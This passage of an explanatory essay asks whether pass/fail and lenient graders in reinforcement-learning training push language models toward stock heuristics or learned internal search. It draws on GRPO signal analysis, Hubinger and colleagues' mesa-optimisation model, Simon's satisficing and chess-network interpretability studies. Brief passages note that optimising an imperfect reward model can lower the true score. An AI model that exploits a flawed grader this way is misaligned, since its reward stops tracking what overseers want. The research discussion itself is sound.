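Training can select much more than this minimum. A pass/fail reward is the same for every acceptable answer, so a model that always tells one acceptable story scores as well as a model that tells thousands. In a toy experiment, Dymetman trained a model to write strings of three symbols, which passed if the first and last symbols matched. Nine of the 27 possible strings passed, but the model could see only the previous symbol when choosing the next. When the reward outweighed staying close to the original model by enough, the trained model put more than 99% of its probability on one string. Selection beyond the minimum narrows the range of answers without making them more acceptable.

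Bits are also a poor guide to how difficult a task is, because a task with many acceptable answers can still require a complicated process. A forum critic of Yudkowsky's measure gave the example of two tasks that each involve filling in ten million binary digits. Making all the digits identical takes 9,999,999 bits because there are only two solutions, but a few lines of code can do it. Making the digits play as a pleasant song is much harder, even though it has far more solutions and so takes fewer bits. In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky said he was measuring the size of the target, not describing any particular way of searching for it.

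### Why pass/fail training runs out of signal

The pass rate also affects how much a model learns from each prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, has the model answer each prompt several times, often eight or sixteen. A grader marks each answer 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the answers pass or all of them fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that group.

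With a pass rate of p, the chance that a group of eight contains both passes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. The variance of the reward, which measures how much rewards differ between answers, is p(1 − p) and is highest when half the answers pass.

| Pass rate | Bits of selection left | Reward variance | Chance of a mixed group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.04 (the Sunday contract) | 4.6 | 0.038 | 28% |
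| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 8% |

A model that passes a prompt 99% of the time has almost nothing left to gain on it, and 92% of its groups produce no signal. A model that passes one time in a thousand has much more to gain, but its groups produce a signal even less often. A weak signal can therefore mean either that the model has mastered a prompt or that it almost never passes it.

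Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated the exact size of the change in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If k of G answers to a prompt pass, the prompt's contribution to the training update equals √(k(G − k))/G times the contrast between its passing and failing answers. The first factor is 0.5 when four of eight answers pass, 0.33 when seven pass and zero when all eight pass. A group with one failure therefore gets about two-thirds of the weight of an evenly split group, so the signal fades mostly because mixed groups become rare as the pass rate rises. Averaged over all groups of eight, the factor is about 6% as large at a pass rate of 0.99 as at 0.5.

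Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using records of how often the model Llama-3.1-8B had solved each one in 64 attempts. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal, compared with 17% for groups of 64. The model had solved 7.2% of the problems every time and 4% never, so, judging by those attempts, larger groups would not help with these problems. Writing prompts could have a different spread of pass rates.

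They also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, and the share of groups with no signal rose towards 100% as pass rates improved. The simulation represented each prompt by a single adjustable number, so, unlike in a real language model, progress on one prompt could not affect another.

Other pass/fail methods have the same end point. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several popular methods each increase some function of the pass rate, and each function is highest when all the answers pass. Rejection sampling, which trains the model only on its own passing answers, increases the logarithm of the pass rate and so directly reduces the bits of selection left. GRPO approximately increases the arcsine of the square root of the pass rate. The choice of function affects how much weight training gives to easy and hard prompts.

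### When graded scores barely differ

Many graders score answers on a scale instead of passing or failing them. Training can still slow down if the scores are too close together. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which are AI models that score answers in place of human graders.

They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the starting model's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, and actual training may take longer still. The proof assumes very small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

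A grader can therefore rank every answer correctly and still train a model slowly. Suppose one grader scores three stories 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, and another scores them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Both agree on which story is best, but the first scores it only slightly above the others. The argument about judgement tasks assumes a grader close to the first one, who may well have a favourite but scores all acceptable answers nearly equally.

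To test this, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a larger relative of the model that Scherlis and Belrose measured, on a standard set of user requests. An existing reward model stood in for true human preferences. The researchers trained five other reward models to imitate it, each on a different mixture of examples. They also made a version of the existing model that kept its rankings but squeezed the scores closer together. All the reward models used the same overall scale, so differences in variance came from how far apart each one scored the answers to a prompt.

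The squeezed version ranked every pair of answers correctly, but it improved the model's true score more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the data, a reward model's initial variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in the true score. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models. The advantage of high variance also did not always last. When training continued long enough with an imperfect reward model, the true score levelled off sooner and could fall.

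The main experiments used a method that subtracts the average score but doesn't divide by the spread of scores. GRPO also divides by the spread, which enlarges small differences. Nearly equal scores for three stories could therefore create more pressure under GRPO than the experiments suggest. The signal disappears completely only when the scores are exactly tied, such as when all eight answers pass under a pass/fail reward.

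An earlier theorem covers the case where all the answers are about equally bad. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that a prompt's expected gradient becomes very small whenever its rewards barely vary, even if the average reward is far from the best possible. Three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined contained many such prompts, and reinforcement learning did little to raise their rewards.

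Raising the learning rate or making the model's answers more random did not solve the problem. Brief supervised training, in which the model imitates good examples, worked much better. On some datasets, supervised training on examples for 1% of the prompts was enough for later reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on examples for all the prompts. The task and the grader stayed the same, so the improvement came from a better starting model.

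### The prompts that stay hard

The signal from a solved prompt fades, but developers can choose which of a training run's thousands of prompts to use. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong noticed that more and more prompts produced only correct answers as they trained a model on mathematics problems. They discarded every prompt whose answers were all right or all wrong, and kept sampling others until each batch was full of prompts with both right and wrong answers. Adding this step to several earlier improvements raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

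The same filter also appears outside mathematics, in *Writing-Zero* (2025), a paper on training models to write. Developers who reward a story for beating another story need the filter less, because one of two acceptable stories can still beat the other.

Even without a filter, unsolved prompts can come to dominate the updates. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) discusses a GRPO run that used only 30 prompts and returned to each about 80 times. To explain the model's behaviour, the paper suggests that a prompt stopped contributing once all its answers earned the same reward, so the few prompts that still had mixed rewards dominated. It does not confirm this, because the number of prompts that had stopped contributing was not recorded. The paper contrasts GRPO with a method that compares slightly altered copies of the whole model over a batch of prompts.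 That method can keep its training signal even when the model has mastered some of the prompts.

The hardest prompts are difficult to learn from because passes are so rare. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups gave no signal at the worst point of training, when pass rates were so low that most groups contained only failures. Filtering doesn't solve this. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that a filter with a fixed group size discards most of the hard prompts along with the easy ones, which concentrates training on prompts of middling difficulty. It proposes sampling more answers to the harder prompts instead. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, a group of eight answers has a less than 1% chance of containing a pass, but a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance.

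A rare passing answer has a large effect. GRPO gives the only passing answer in a group of eight about 2.6 times the weight of a passing answer in an evenly split group. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the weight of rare correct answers further. But Davis and Recht note that these methods can't make progress if neither the model nor the engineers can produce a correct answer.

Judgement tasks have hard prompts too. A model that reliably writes a passable lighthouse story may fail most of the time if the story has to be a diary that makes sense both forwards and backwards. Suppose a training set has 950 ordinary story prompts, with a pass rate of 99.9%, and 50 prompts like the diary, with a pass rate of 10%. If the model answers each prompt eight times, about 8 of the ordinary prompts and 28 of the hard ones will produce both passes and failures. Only these mixed groups can change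 the model. Nearly four-fifths of them come from the hard prompts, which make up 5% of the set, so training mostly favours whatever helps with prompts like the diary.

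## When is internal search worth learning, and does a wider target change that?

A model could get better at the diary prompt by picking up new habits, such as ending every entry on a sentence that fits either direction, or by learning to try out entries internally until one works both ways. According to the argument's fourth premise, such habits are enough when a task requires little selection. But a search procedure would also be enough, so the premise needs a comparison of how hard each would be to learn.

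### The 2019 toy model

Hubinger and colleagues made this comparison with a small mathematical model. An environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training can supply P bits of selection in total, where P is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Training can use these bits to tune the network's responses to particular situations, which produces heuristics, or to build a general procedure that does further selection whenever the network runs.

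Suppose the procedure supplies x bits in each situation. Reliably picking the best of eight candidates, for example, supplies three bits. Building the procedure costs training f(x) bits, which leaves P − f(x) for tuning. Tuning for one situation doesn't help with any other, so each situation gets only (P − f(x))/N. The procedure works in full everywhere, so it adds x to every situation. The total for each situation is therefore

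(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest, provided that f(x) is no more than P.

As an invented example, suppose P is one million bits, and learning a procedure that supplies three bits at run time uses 100,000 of them. If there are 1,000 kinds of situation (N = 1,000), heuristics alone give each kind 1,000 bits, while adding the procedure gives 900 + 3, which is worse. With 100,000 kinds, heuristics alone give 10 bits and the mixture gives 9 + 3, which is better. The procedure starts to help at about 33,000 kinds. In general, another bit of run-time selection is worth learning if it uses fewer than N bits of training. P doesn't appear in that rule, so in this model longer training favors search only if P was previously too small to learn it.

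Hubinger and colleagues called several of their assumptions questionable. N is vague because it depends on how finely one divides the environment. Bail rulings could count as one kind of situation or as many kinds as there are defendants. The model also assumes that learning to search is about equally hard however varied the environment is. A reader of the online version thought this plainly false, because a useful search procedure has to contain knowledge of its domain, and some problems that are very hard in general become easy when they have a particular structure. One author replied that the difficulty would vary somewhat, but that environments probably differ more in how much optimisation they need than in how hard optimisation is to learn. The reader had the opposite intuition, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

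### Adding a standard that is good enough

In the 2019 model, more bits are always better, so it cannot represent a grader who is satisfied once an answer is good enough. The following extension, which is not in the 2019 paper, adds such a grader. Its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose there are N kinds of situation, and each needs B bits of selection before the answer passes, after which more bits bring no further reward. To learn heuristics, training has to supply B bits separately for each kind, or N × B in total. Suppose also that learning a search procedure good enough for all of them takes a fixed number of bits, F. Search then takes fewer bits than heuristics whenever N × B is greater than F.

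| Kinds of situation (N) | Bits needed in each (B) | Cost of heuristics (N × B) | Cost of search (F) | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1 million | 5 million | Heuristics |
| 1 million | 10 | 10 million | 5 million | Search |
| 100 million | 1 | 100 million | 5 million | Search |

With a million kinds of situation, the fourth premise holds. Heuristics require fewer bits in total than search when half of the starting model's answers pass (one bit per kind), and search requires fewer when about one in a thousand passes (ten bits per kind). With 100 million kinds, search requires fewer bits even under the looser standard. The break-even point, F/N, is then only 0.05 bits per kind, so heuristics would require fewer only if the starting model already passed about 97% of the time.

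The table assumes that weak search takes as much training to learn as strong search, and the fourth premise depends heavily on this. Suppose instead that a model could learn search piece by piece, using k training bits for each bit that search supplies. Search would then need k × B training bits, and heuristics would need N × B. B cancels, so a looser standard would favour neither search nor heuristics.

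A looser standard could even favour search if each additional bit of search took more resources than the last. If B bits of search take 200,000 × B² units and there are a million kinds of situation, then at ten bits search takes 20 million units and heuristics take 10 million. At one bit, a weak search is good enough, and it takes only 200,000 units while heuristics take a million.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that search may be hard to learn because gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, and a search procedure may not improve the score at all until a significant portion of it is in place. The forum post *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues instead that search will appear as a messy stack of heuristics combined with search-like abilities, that current models probably already have some form of this, and that it strengthens gradually. If that is right, search can start to help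 when little of it is in place, and loosening the standard does much less to keep models from learning it.

### Stock answers that serve many prompts

Both versions of the model count the situations that need separate policies. Another reader of the 2019 post objected that real tasks often share a policy. GPT-2, an early language model, did well on many tasks by predicting text in the same way. More situations can share a policy when each has many acceptable answers. A plot in which someone waits for a person who turns out to be dead would work for a story about a lighthouse keeper, a night nurse or a ferry captain, whereas a quiet bishop move that wins one chess puzzle loses most others.

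Suppose there are 1,000 prompts and many stock patterns, each of which suits a random half of the prompts. The first pattern covers about 500 prompts, the second covers about half of the remainder, and after ten patterns only about one prompt is left. If each pattern instead suits one prompt in a thousand, it takes about 6,900 random patterns to leave only one prompt uncovered. That is more than the number of prompts, so it would be more efficient to fit a separate answer to each one. Widening the acceptable sets therefore reduces the effective N from 1,000 to about ten.

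Sharing answers across situations can reverse the result in the last row of the table. With 100 million kinds of situation and one bit needed for each, heuristics need 100 million bits if nothing is shared. If each stock answer serves 20 kinds of situation, they need 5 million bits, the same as search. With more sharing, they need fewer bits than search. A looser standard therefore helps heuristics in two ways, because each answer needs fewer bits and can serve more prompts.

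Real prompts are harder to cover with a few patterns than random ones are. Ten patterns might cover 950 ordinary story prompts but none of the 50 that resemble the diary. Rulings have less in common with each other than stories do. "Release on conditions" may be a suitable order in many bail cases, but the facts and the losing side's best argument differ from case to case, so a ruling copied from another file would get them wrong.

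The model also has to choose a pattern that suits the prompt. It may learn simple heuristics, such as using the rescue plot whenever the prompt mentions a storm. If it instead checked each of its ten plots against the prompt, it would be performing a small internal search, even though the standard was loose and the plots were stock.

### Experiments that vary the number of tasks

Researchers have tested the effect of variety directly, though on much simpler problems than writing. They train small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on sets of related problems and check whether the networks memorise those problems or learn a general method. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), the task was to predict numbers from a few examples. Networks learned to solve new problems only if they had trained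 on enough different ones. Above a threshold somewhat below 32,768 problems, they did as well on new problems as ridge regression, a standard general formula for the task.

That agrees with the toy model's main prediction, but later work complicates the explanation. The toy model has a fixed training budget that memorising many cases would exhaust. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) instead attributes the switch to the relative speeds at which one part of the network memorises and another generalises, not to running out of room to memorise. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains the switch as a trade-off between fitting the training data and keeping the method simple. Its experiments also found more memorisation in wider networks, as if the penalty for complexity were smaller in larger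 networks. With the same number of tasks, a small network could therefore learn a general method while a large one still relies on stored answers.

However, a general method is not necessarily a search. Ridge regression calculates its answer directly, without comparing candidates. These experiments show that variety can favour working out an answer over remembering it, which is only part of what the 2019 paper predicts. Each regression problem also had a single right value, so the experiments test the effect of N but not the effect of a looser standard.

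### Short programs and fast programs

Hubinger and colleagues' other main reason to expect search is compression. Training tends to favour simple policies, and a search procedure can be a very short way to describe complicated behaviour. In their example, a network has to output a path through one long maze. A general program for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn in the path. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a general maze-solver even when the network is trained on only that maze.

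Widening the set of acceptable answers can make the simplest acceptable policy simpler but never more complex, because every policy that met the narrower standard still meets the wider one.

Accepting more answers can make the simplest passing policy simpler without making it a heuristic, because a search can be simpler than a stored answer. Suppose a grader accepts only one winding route through a large maze, chosen arbitrarily. The network has to store every turn. If the grader also accepts the shortest route, the simplest passing policy may be a program that compares routes and returns the shortest, because that program takes less space than the list of turns. If the grader accepts any route through the maze, the simplest policy becomes a heuristic in many mazes, since following the right-hand wall works without comparing routes.

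Description length also ignores how long a program takes to run. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov illustrates this with bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Bogosort may be the shortest sorting program, but it is far too slow for a long list. Human programmers favour short programs to save their own time. A neural network has different limits, which Vendrov imagines as at most 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Evaluating many candidates would use up a lot of that allowance.

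A commenter replied that simple behaviours still have an advantage because more parameter settings produce them, so a process that starts from random settings is more likely to reach one. Vendrov doubted that this creates much pressure towards short descriptions. John Wentworth, another writer on AI alignment, objected that good search isn't brute force. With heuristics that work across many problems, search can take far less computation than checking every candidate.

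Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of this dispute. They expected penalties on description length to favour mesa-optimisers and penalties on running time to disfavour them, since a network under time pressure does better if training has already worked out the useful rules. They also thought that letting a system save intermediate results would favour search by giving it more time to finish its calculations. A loose standard may make search more practical under a time limit, because the search can stop sooner. A network limited to 50 steps may be unable to find the best of a million plots, but it may need only two or three attempts to find a passable one.

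### Do heuristics suffice for every realistic task?

One commenter said that heuristics could reach any level of performance, given a large enough model and enough training, but had to make an exception for the hash game. In this game, players add A or B to a string, and SHA-256 scrambles the string after every turn. The game is more relevant to the question of acceptable answers than its inventor claimed.

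The two-player version starts from an empty string, so there are only 1,023 positions in which a player might have to choose a letter. A table with one entry for each position would play perfectly without any search. The inventor also suggested a one-player version that starts from a random string. The player chooses all ten letters, which allows 1,024 sequences. About half of them should win, so the target is very wide and hitting it takes only one bit of selection.

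Heuristics still don't help, because nothing visible in the starting string indicates which sequences will win. A player who never calculates the hash wins about half the time, while one who tests up to ten sequences before choosing wins about 99.9% of the time. Ten fixed sequences would include a winner for nearly all of 1,000 starting strings, as the ten stock plots did, but the player would still have to calculate the hash to find which sequence wins for a given string. So a large number of acceptable answers is not enough to make heuristics sufficient. There must also be a recognisable connection between the prompt and the answers that will pass, and story prompts have many such connections.

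Even here, training might not produce search. The network would have to learn to calculate SHA-256 internally, and an almost correct calculation gets no credit. The commenter who had conceded the point about the game later became less sure, and wondered whether a network might reach some accuracy on the one-player version without search.

Other commenters looked for more realistic examples. One suggested machine learning itself, which seems hard to do without search. The defender of heuristics replied that people learn reasonably well without searching, depending on how loosely one uses the word. The first commenter then described a child playing logic puzzles. In a new game, she makes random attempts and backtracks. She gradually recognises solutions earlier, sometimes at once, until the puzzles get harder and she returns to trial and error. The defender agreed that this is search, but said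 it requires a model of how the system works, such as the rules of a game, and that people usually lack one.

That reply matters for judgement tasks because, to search well, a system has to identify its options, predict what each would lead to and evaluate the result. The rules of chess determine the legal moves and what each one does to the board. A model searching among stories has to predict what a grader will think of each plot, and if its predictions are poor, comparing twenty plots may work little better than writing the first. Learning to search therefore includes learning to make those predictions, however many stories would pass.

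Chess has since provided the best evidence on the dispute. In the 2019 thread, one of the paper's authors estimated that AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with hand-written search, would play at about International Master level without the search, and suspected that the network did some searching internally. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading search-based chess engine, using 15 billion data points from 10 million games. Without any explicit search, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, though it could not match Stockfish perfectly. The network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also plays at grandmaster level while choosing each move in a single pass.

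These results show that a network can play superb chess without hand-written search, but the network may have learned to search, so we can't conclude that heuristics alone are enough. The forum post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes direct optimisation, such as search, which assesses options when the system runs, from amortised optimisation, which learns a mapping from inputs to solutions in advance. Researchers can't tell from a network's rating which it uses, so they have to examine its internal computations.

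Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They found that the network represents its best future moves internally, and that in some positions its choice depends on these representations. In positions with one clearly best line, a probe, which is a small program trained to read information from the network's internal activity, predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. This is evidence that the network looks ahead along one good line, but it doesn't show that the network compares several. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied the same network and concluded that its learned preferences for certain moves can override the look-ahead. The result looks more like the messy mixture predicted in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* than like either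 pure position in the thread.

Leela's training also limits the comparison with writing. The network learned to predict which moves an external search procedure would examine most in each position. It therefore learned from the results of a search, as a language model learns from texts whose authors may have tried several versions. Neither case shows how much internal search would develop from a pass/fail reward alone.

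### What competence forces an agent to know

Another approach is to work out what an agent must have learned if it performs well, however it was trained. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about agents that can pursue many goals in an environment, where a goal may require up to n steps in a given order. The agent's tolerated failure, δ, is how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it must achieve every such goal at least 90% as often as that agent would. The theorem shows that an accurate *world model*, a set of estimates of what each action leads to, can be recovered from the choices of any agent that meets this standard.

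The proof relies on the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a stiff door opens 70% of the time when the agent pushes it. The agent has to choose between the goal that the door opens at most k times in 100 pushes and the goal that it opens more than k times. As k increases, a competent agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" near 70, so someone who has never seen the door can estimate the probability from the agent's choices.

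If p is the true probability of an outcome, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The guarantee weakens as tolerated failure (δ) grows. For an outcome with a probability of 0.5 and goals of 101 steps, the maximum error in the estimated probability is 0.07 for a perfect agent, 0.10 at δ = 0.5 and 0.22 at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.99 it is 0.71, which is useless because guessing 0.5 for every probability would never be off by more than 0.5. Longer goals offset this, so an agent with δ = 0.9 that can handle 1,001 steps has the same maximum error as a perfect agent at 101. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be perfect without its choices revealing any of these probabilities.

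The theorem covers agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that choose partly at random, but the proof requires δ to be below one half. Exactly one of the two bets about the door must come true, so an agent that picks between them by tossing a coin wins half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent. The coin-tosser therefore meets any standard with a δ of one half or more, even though we can't learn anything about the door from its choices.

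Having many acceptable answers is different from having a high δ. It changes which abilities the goals test, but not how often the agent may fail at them. If nearly every story passes, the best possible writer passes nearly always, and a model that relies on ten stock plots might pass 95% of the time. Its δ is then only about 0.05, which sounds demanding even though the grader's standard is very low.

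Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved related results that address this case more directly. They imply that a model must tell two options apart to perform well only when the gap between their success rates is large. The model's loss relative to the best choice equals the probability of choosing the worse option, multiplied by this gap and divided by the better rate. If one verdict would pass 90% of the time and the other 89%, a model that always picks the worse verdict loses only about 1.1%. If the rates are 90% and 10%, the same model loses about 89%, so a model with a total loss below 5% can pick the worse verdict no more than about 6% of the time.

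This formula is the clearest mathematical support for the fourth premise. When many answers are nearly tied, a model can score well without identifying the best one. But the formula applies equally to the choice between passing and failing answers, where the difference in score is large. A model writing a ruling in Tom's case may not need to identify which verdict is slightly better, but it does need to detect that a ruling that ignores the altar silver will fail.

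Even where these theorems require a world model, they don't require search. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. A model could have learned that defendants with a fixed address usually return to court and still write its bail rulings from a learned pattern, without searching over possible rulings.

The 2025 theorem also applies poorly to writing. It assumes that an agent can get from any state of its environment to any other, but a model that writes by adding words can't return to a shorter draft. And if the environment is just the text so far, predicting the effect of an action is trivial, because the result is always the existing text plus the new word. The theorem would be more informative about a model that negotiates a settlement over many exchanges, where it can't be certain how the other side will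 answer.

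## Does a "good enough" standard produce a system that stops at good enough?

A system that searches needs a rule for when to stop, and a lenient standard could supply one. The classic account of such a rule comes from Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected to the economists' model in which a person ranks every possible outcome and picks the action with the best expected result. He saw no evidence that people make such calculations in choices of any complexity, so he looked for simpler procedures they might follow.

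Simon's main simplification was to give an outcome a value of 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't, as a pass/fail reward does. In his example, a man selling his house regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory and takes the first offer that reaches this boundary. Simon called the boundary an *aspiration level*, a term he borrowed from psychologists. By the following year, he was using "satisfice" for the seller's behaviour.

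A seller who would be satisfied with $16,000 would presumably prefer $25,000. Simon replied that the seller may never face that choice, because he often has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next.

The satisficing seller is still searching, since he examines candidates, compares each with a standard and rejects some. A model that drafts endings internally and writes out the first one it predicts the grader will accept is also searching internally, even though it never looks for the best ending. The lenient standard only shortens the search. If a share p of candidates is acceptable and the system draws them at random, it examines an average of 1/p candidates to find one that passes. That is 2 candidates if half are acceptable, 25 for the Sunday contract and 1,000 if one in a thousand is acceptable.

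Simon thought chess players often search this way. He looked ahead sixteen moves, eight by each player, from two positions in the middle of a game. That many moves allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but because he looked for lines that led to clearly won positions instead of the best move, he had to examine fewer than 100, which is practical for a person with a chessboard.

The same procedure works when a choice has several goals that share no common scale. In Simon's example, a person comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets all three. A judge drafting the ruling in Tom's case could do the same with the six conditions, without working out how much clarity would make up for a weak argument.

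Simon suggested that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, which would tend to leave only one or a few options that qualify. A writer who follows this rule and keeps finding passable plots will start to demand better ones, even if readers' standards haven't changed. Simon called the principle vague and based it on everyday observation. If it holds for a trained model, an easy task could gradually turn a satisficer into something close to a maximiser, a system that looks for the highest-scoring option.

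### When another look is worth its cost

An aspiration level need not be arbitrary. In an appendix, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows how likely each offer is. On any given day, that price equals the average price the seller can expect if he turns down that day's offers and sets his later acceptance prices optimally.

Suppose the seller gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and must sell by Friday. On Friday he has to take whatever he is offered, which averages $15,000, so on Thursday he should accept anything above $15,000. Thursday's offer has a one-in-two chance of beating that, and averages $17,500 when it does. Otherwise he waits for Friday and gets $15,000 on average. Waiting on Wednesday is therefore worth $16,250, and he should accept only offers above that. The more days he has left, the higher his standard should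 be. Simon added that real sellers rarely know the odds, so they start with a high price and adjust it as they see offers.

Searching often has a direct cost too, such as time or computation. The general rule is to keep looking while the expected gain from one more look exceeds its cost. If b is the score of the best candidate so far, X is the score of the next and c is the cost of looking, the system should continue while

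E[max(X − b, 0)] > c

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left-hand side is (1 − b)²/2. With a penalty of 0.02 per look, the system should stop once it finds a candidate scoring at least 0.8, which takes five looks on average. With a penalty of 0.0002, it should continue until it finds one scoring at least 0.98, which takes fifty on average. A system that follows this rule resembles a satisficer when the penalty is large and becomes more like a maximiser as the penalty shrinks.

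With a pass/fail reward, a model has nothing more to gain once a draft passes. The table below compares a model that submits its first draft with one that keeps drafting until a draft passes. It assumes that the second model can recognise a passing draft, that a pass earns 1, and that each draft after the first subtracts 0.01.

| Pass rate | Average drafts examined | Reward gained by searching, after costs |
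|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.81 |
| 0.04 (the Sunday contract) | 25 | 0.72 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | −8.99 |

The top row supports the argument about judgement tasks, because a model that already passes 99% of the time gains almost nothing by comparing drafts. But search is also a waste at the bottom of the table, where it takes far more effort than a pass is worth. The gain is largest in between. Under the table's assumptions, it peaks at a pass rate of 10%, the rate assumed earlier for prompts like the diary that reads both ways. A task with a huge number of acceptable answers can have any of the pass rates in this table.

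The gains would be smaller for a model that predicted the grader's verdict poorly. It is also harder to define what each look uses up in a neural network than in a house sale. A typical language model performs the same number of internal steps for every token, so ending a search halfway through those steps saves no time. As Vendrov argued, search instead uses up capacity that the network could devote to something else.

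### How long chess players think

People seem to follow a rough version of the stopping rule. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed about 12.5 million Lichess games. To estimate how much a player could gain by thinking about a position, they had the chess engine Stockfish choose a move after a very shallow search and again after a deep one. They measured this gain as the difference in winning chances between the two moves, as judged by the deep search.

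In one example chess position, the shallow search captures a pawn with the queen. The deep search finds that this allows a rook sacrifice and then checkmate, so it moves the queen elsewhere. Further thought is very valuable in that position, but its value is zero when both searches choose the same move.

Players thought longer when further thought was worth more, under all eleven time limits the researchers examined. As the benefit rose from zero to a 40-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. Stronger players adjusted their time more closely to the benefit, though the difference was modest.

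Players can't know what more thinking will reveal until they do it. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected benefit of thinking longer, which is high when several moves look about equally good but their true values are uncertain. This expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Players spent longer on positions with a high expected benefit even when their likely first choice was already the best move.

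Players also had a reason to save time, since they lose if their clock runs out. The researchers measured how winning chances fall as a player uses up time, and the best policy given that decline reproduced the broad pattern of thinking times. However, players following that policy would move faster and faster as their clocks ran down, while real players were slowest in the middle of the game, perhaps because they had prepared their opening moves. The study also used an engine's deep search as a stand-in for human thought, although its results held up under several other ways of estimating the benefit of thinking.

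These results make it unlikely that the number of good options determines how much thought a choice deserves. A player who knows that five moves are equally good has no reason to think about which to play, but may have strong reason to if the moves only look equally good. Similarly, a novelist with twenty promising plots doesn't need to compare them further if all twenty are certain to clear the pass mark, but comparison is worthwhile if there is any doubt about which ones will.

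### Designing a house and writing a fugue

Chess still has definite rules and definite results. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) asked whether search also describes work with no clear test of success and no fixed list of options. His main example was an architect designing a house. The client supplies a budget and a number of rooms, but the architect might consider a geodesic dome or an A-frame, and could build the house from marble, camel hide or ice.

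Simon argued that the architect handles this open problem by breaking it into a series of smaller, much better-defined ones. Thinking about the heating system reminds the architect of the indoor temperature it has to maintain, the coldest weather it will face and how fast the walls lose heat. The architect can then compare fuels and ways of distributing the heat. Each decision adds requirements for the next, so the problem becomes more definite as the work goes on.

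He based this account partly on Walter Reitman's study of a composer who thought aloud while writing a fugue. The composer began with almost no requirements beyond producing a fugue, and generated the rest along the way. Writing the lighthouse story also creates requirements, such as that the boat has to arrive before the keeper can marry.

If Simon was right, a task with countless acceptable results can still involve a great deal of search within its smaller problems. But he gave memory an equally large role. He described a system that recognises features of the current design and retrieves relevant facts, requirements and options, much as a heuristic links a pattern to a response. Search then chooses among what memory supplies. He also made an exception for an architect who reuses a standard design, as a writer might reuse the stock lighthouse plot.

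Simon's evidence came mostly from people and early computer programs, so it can't establish what a neural network will learn. But it is evidence against assuming that open-ended tasks need no search. The need for search depends on whether a standard answer is acceptable, and a grader who accepts many answers may still reject all the standard ones.

### What a pass mark does to a maximiser

Simon's seller stops because he has a stopping rule. Training a model with a pass-mark grader doesn't necessarily teach it such a rule, because the pass mark determines which answers earn reward, and a maximiser can earn that reward as well as a satisficer can.

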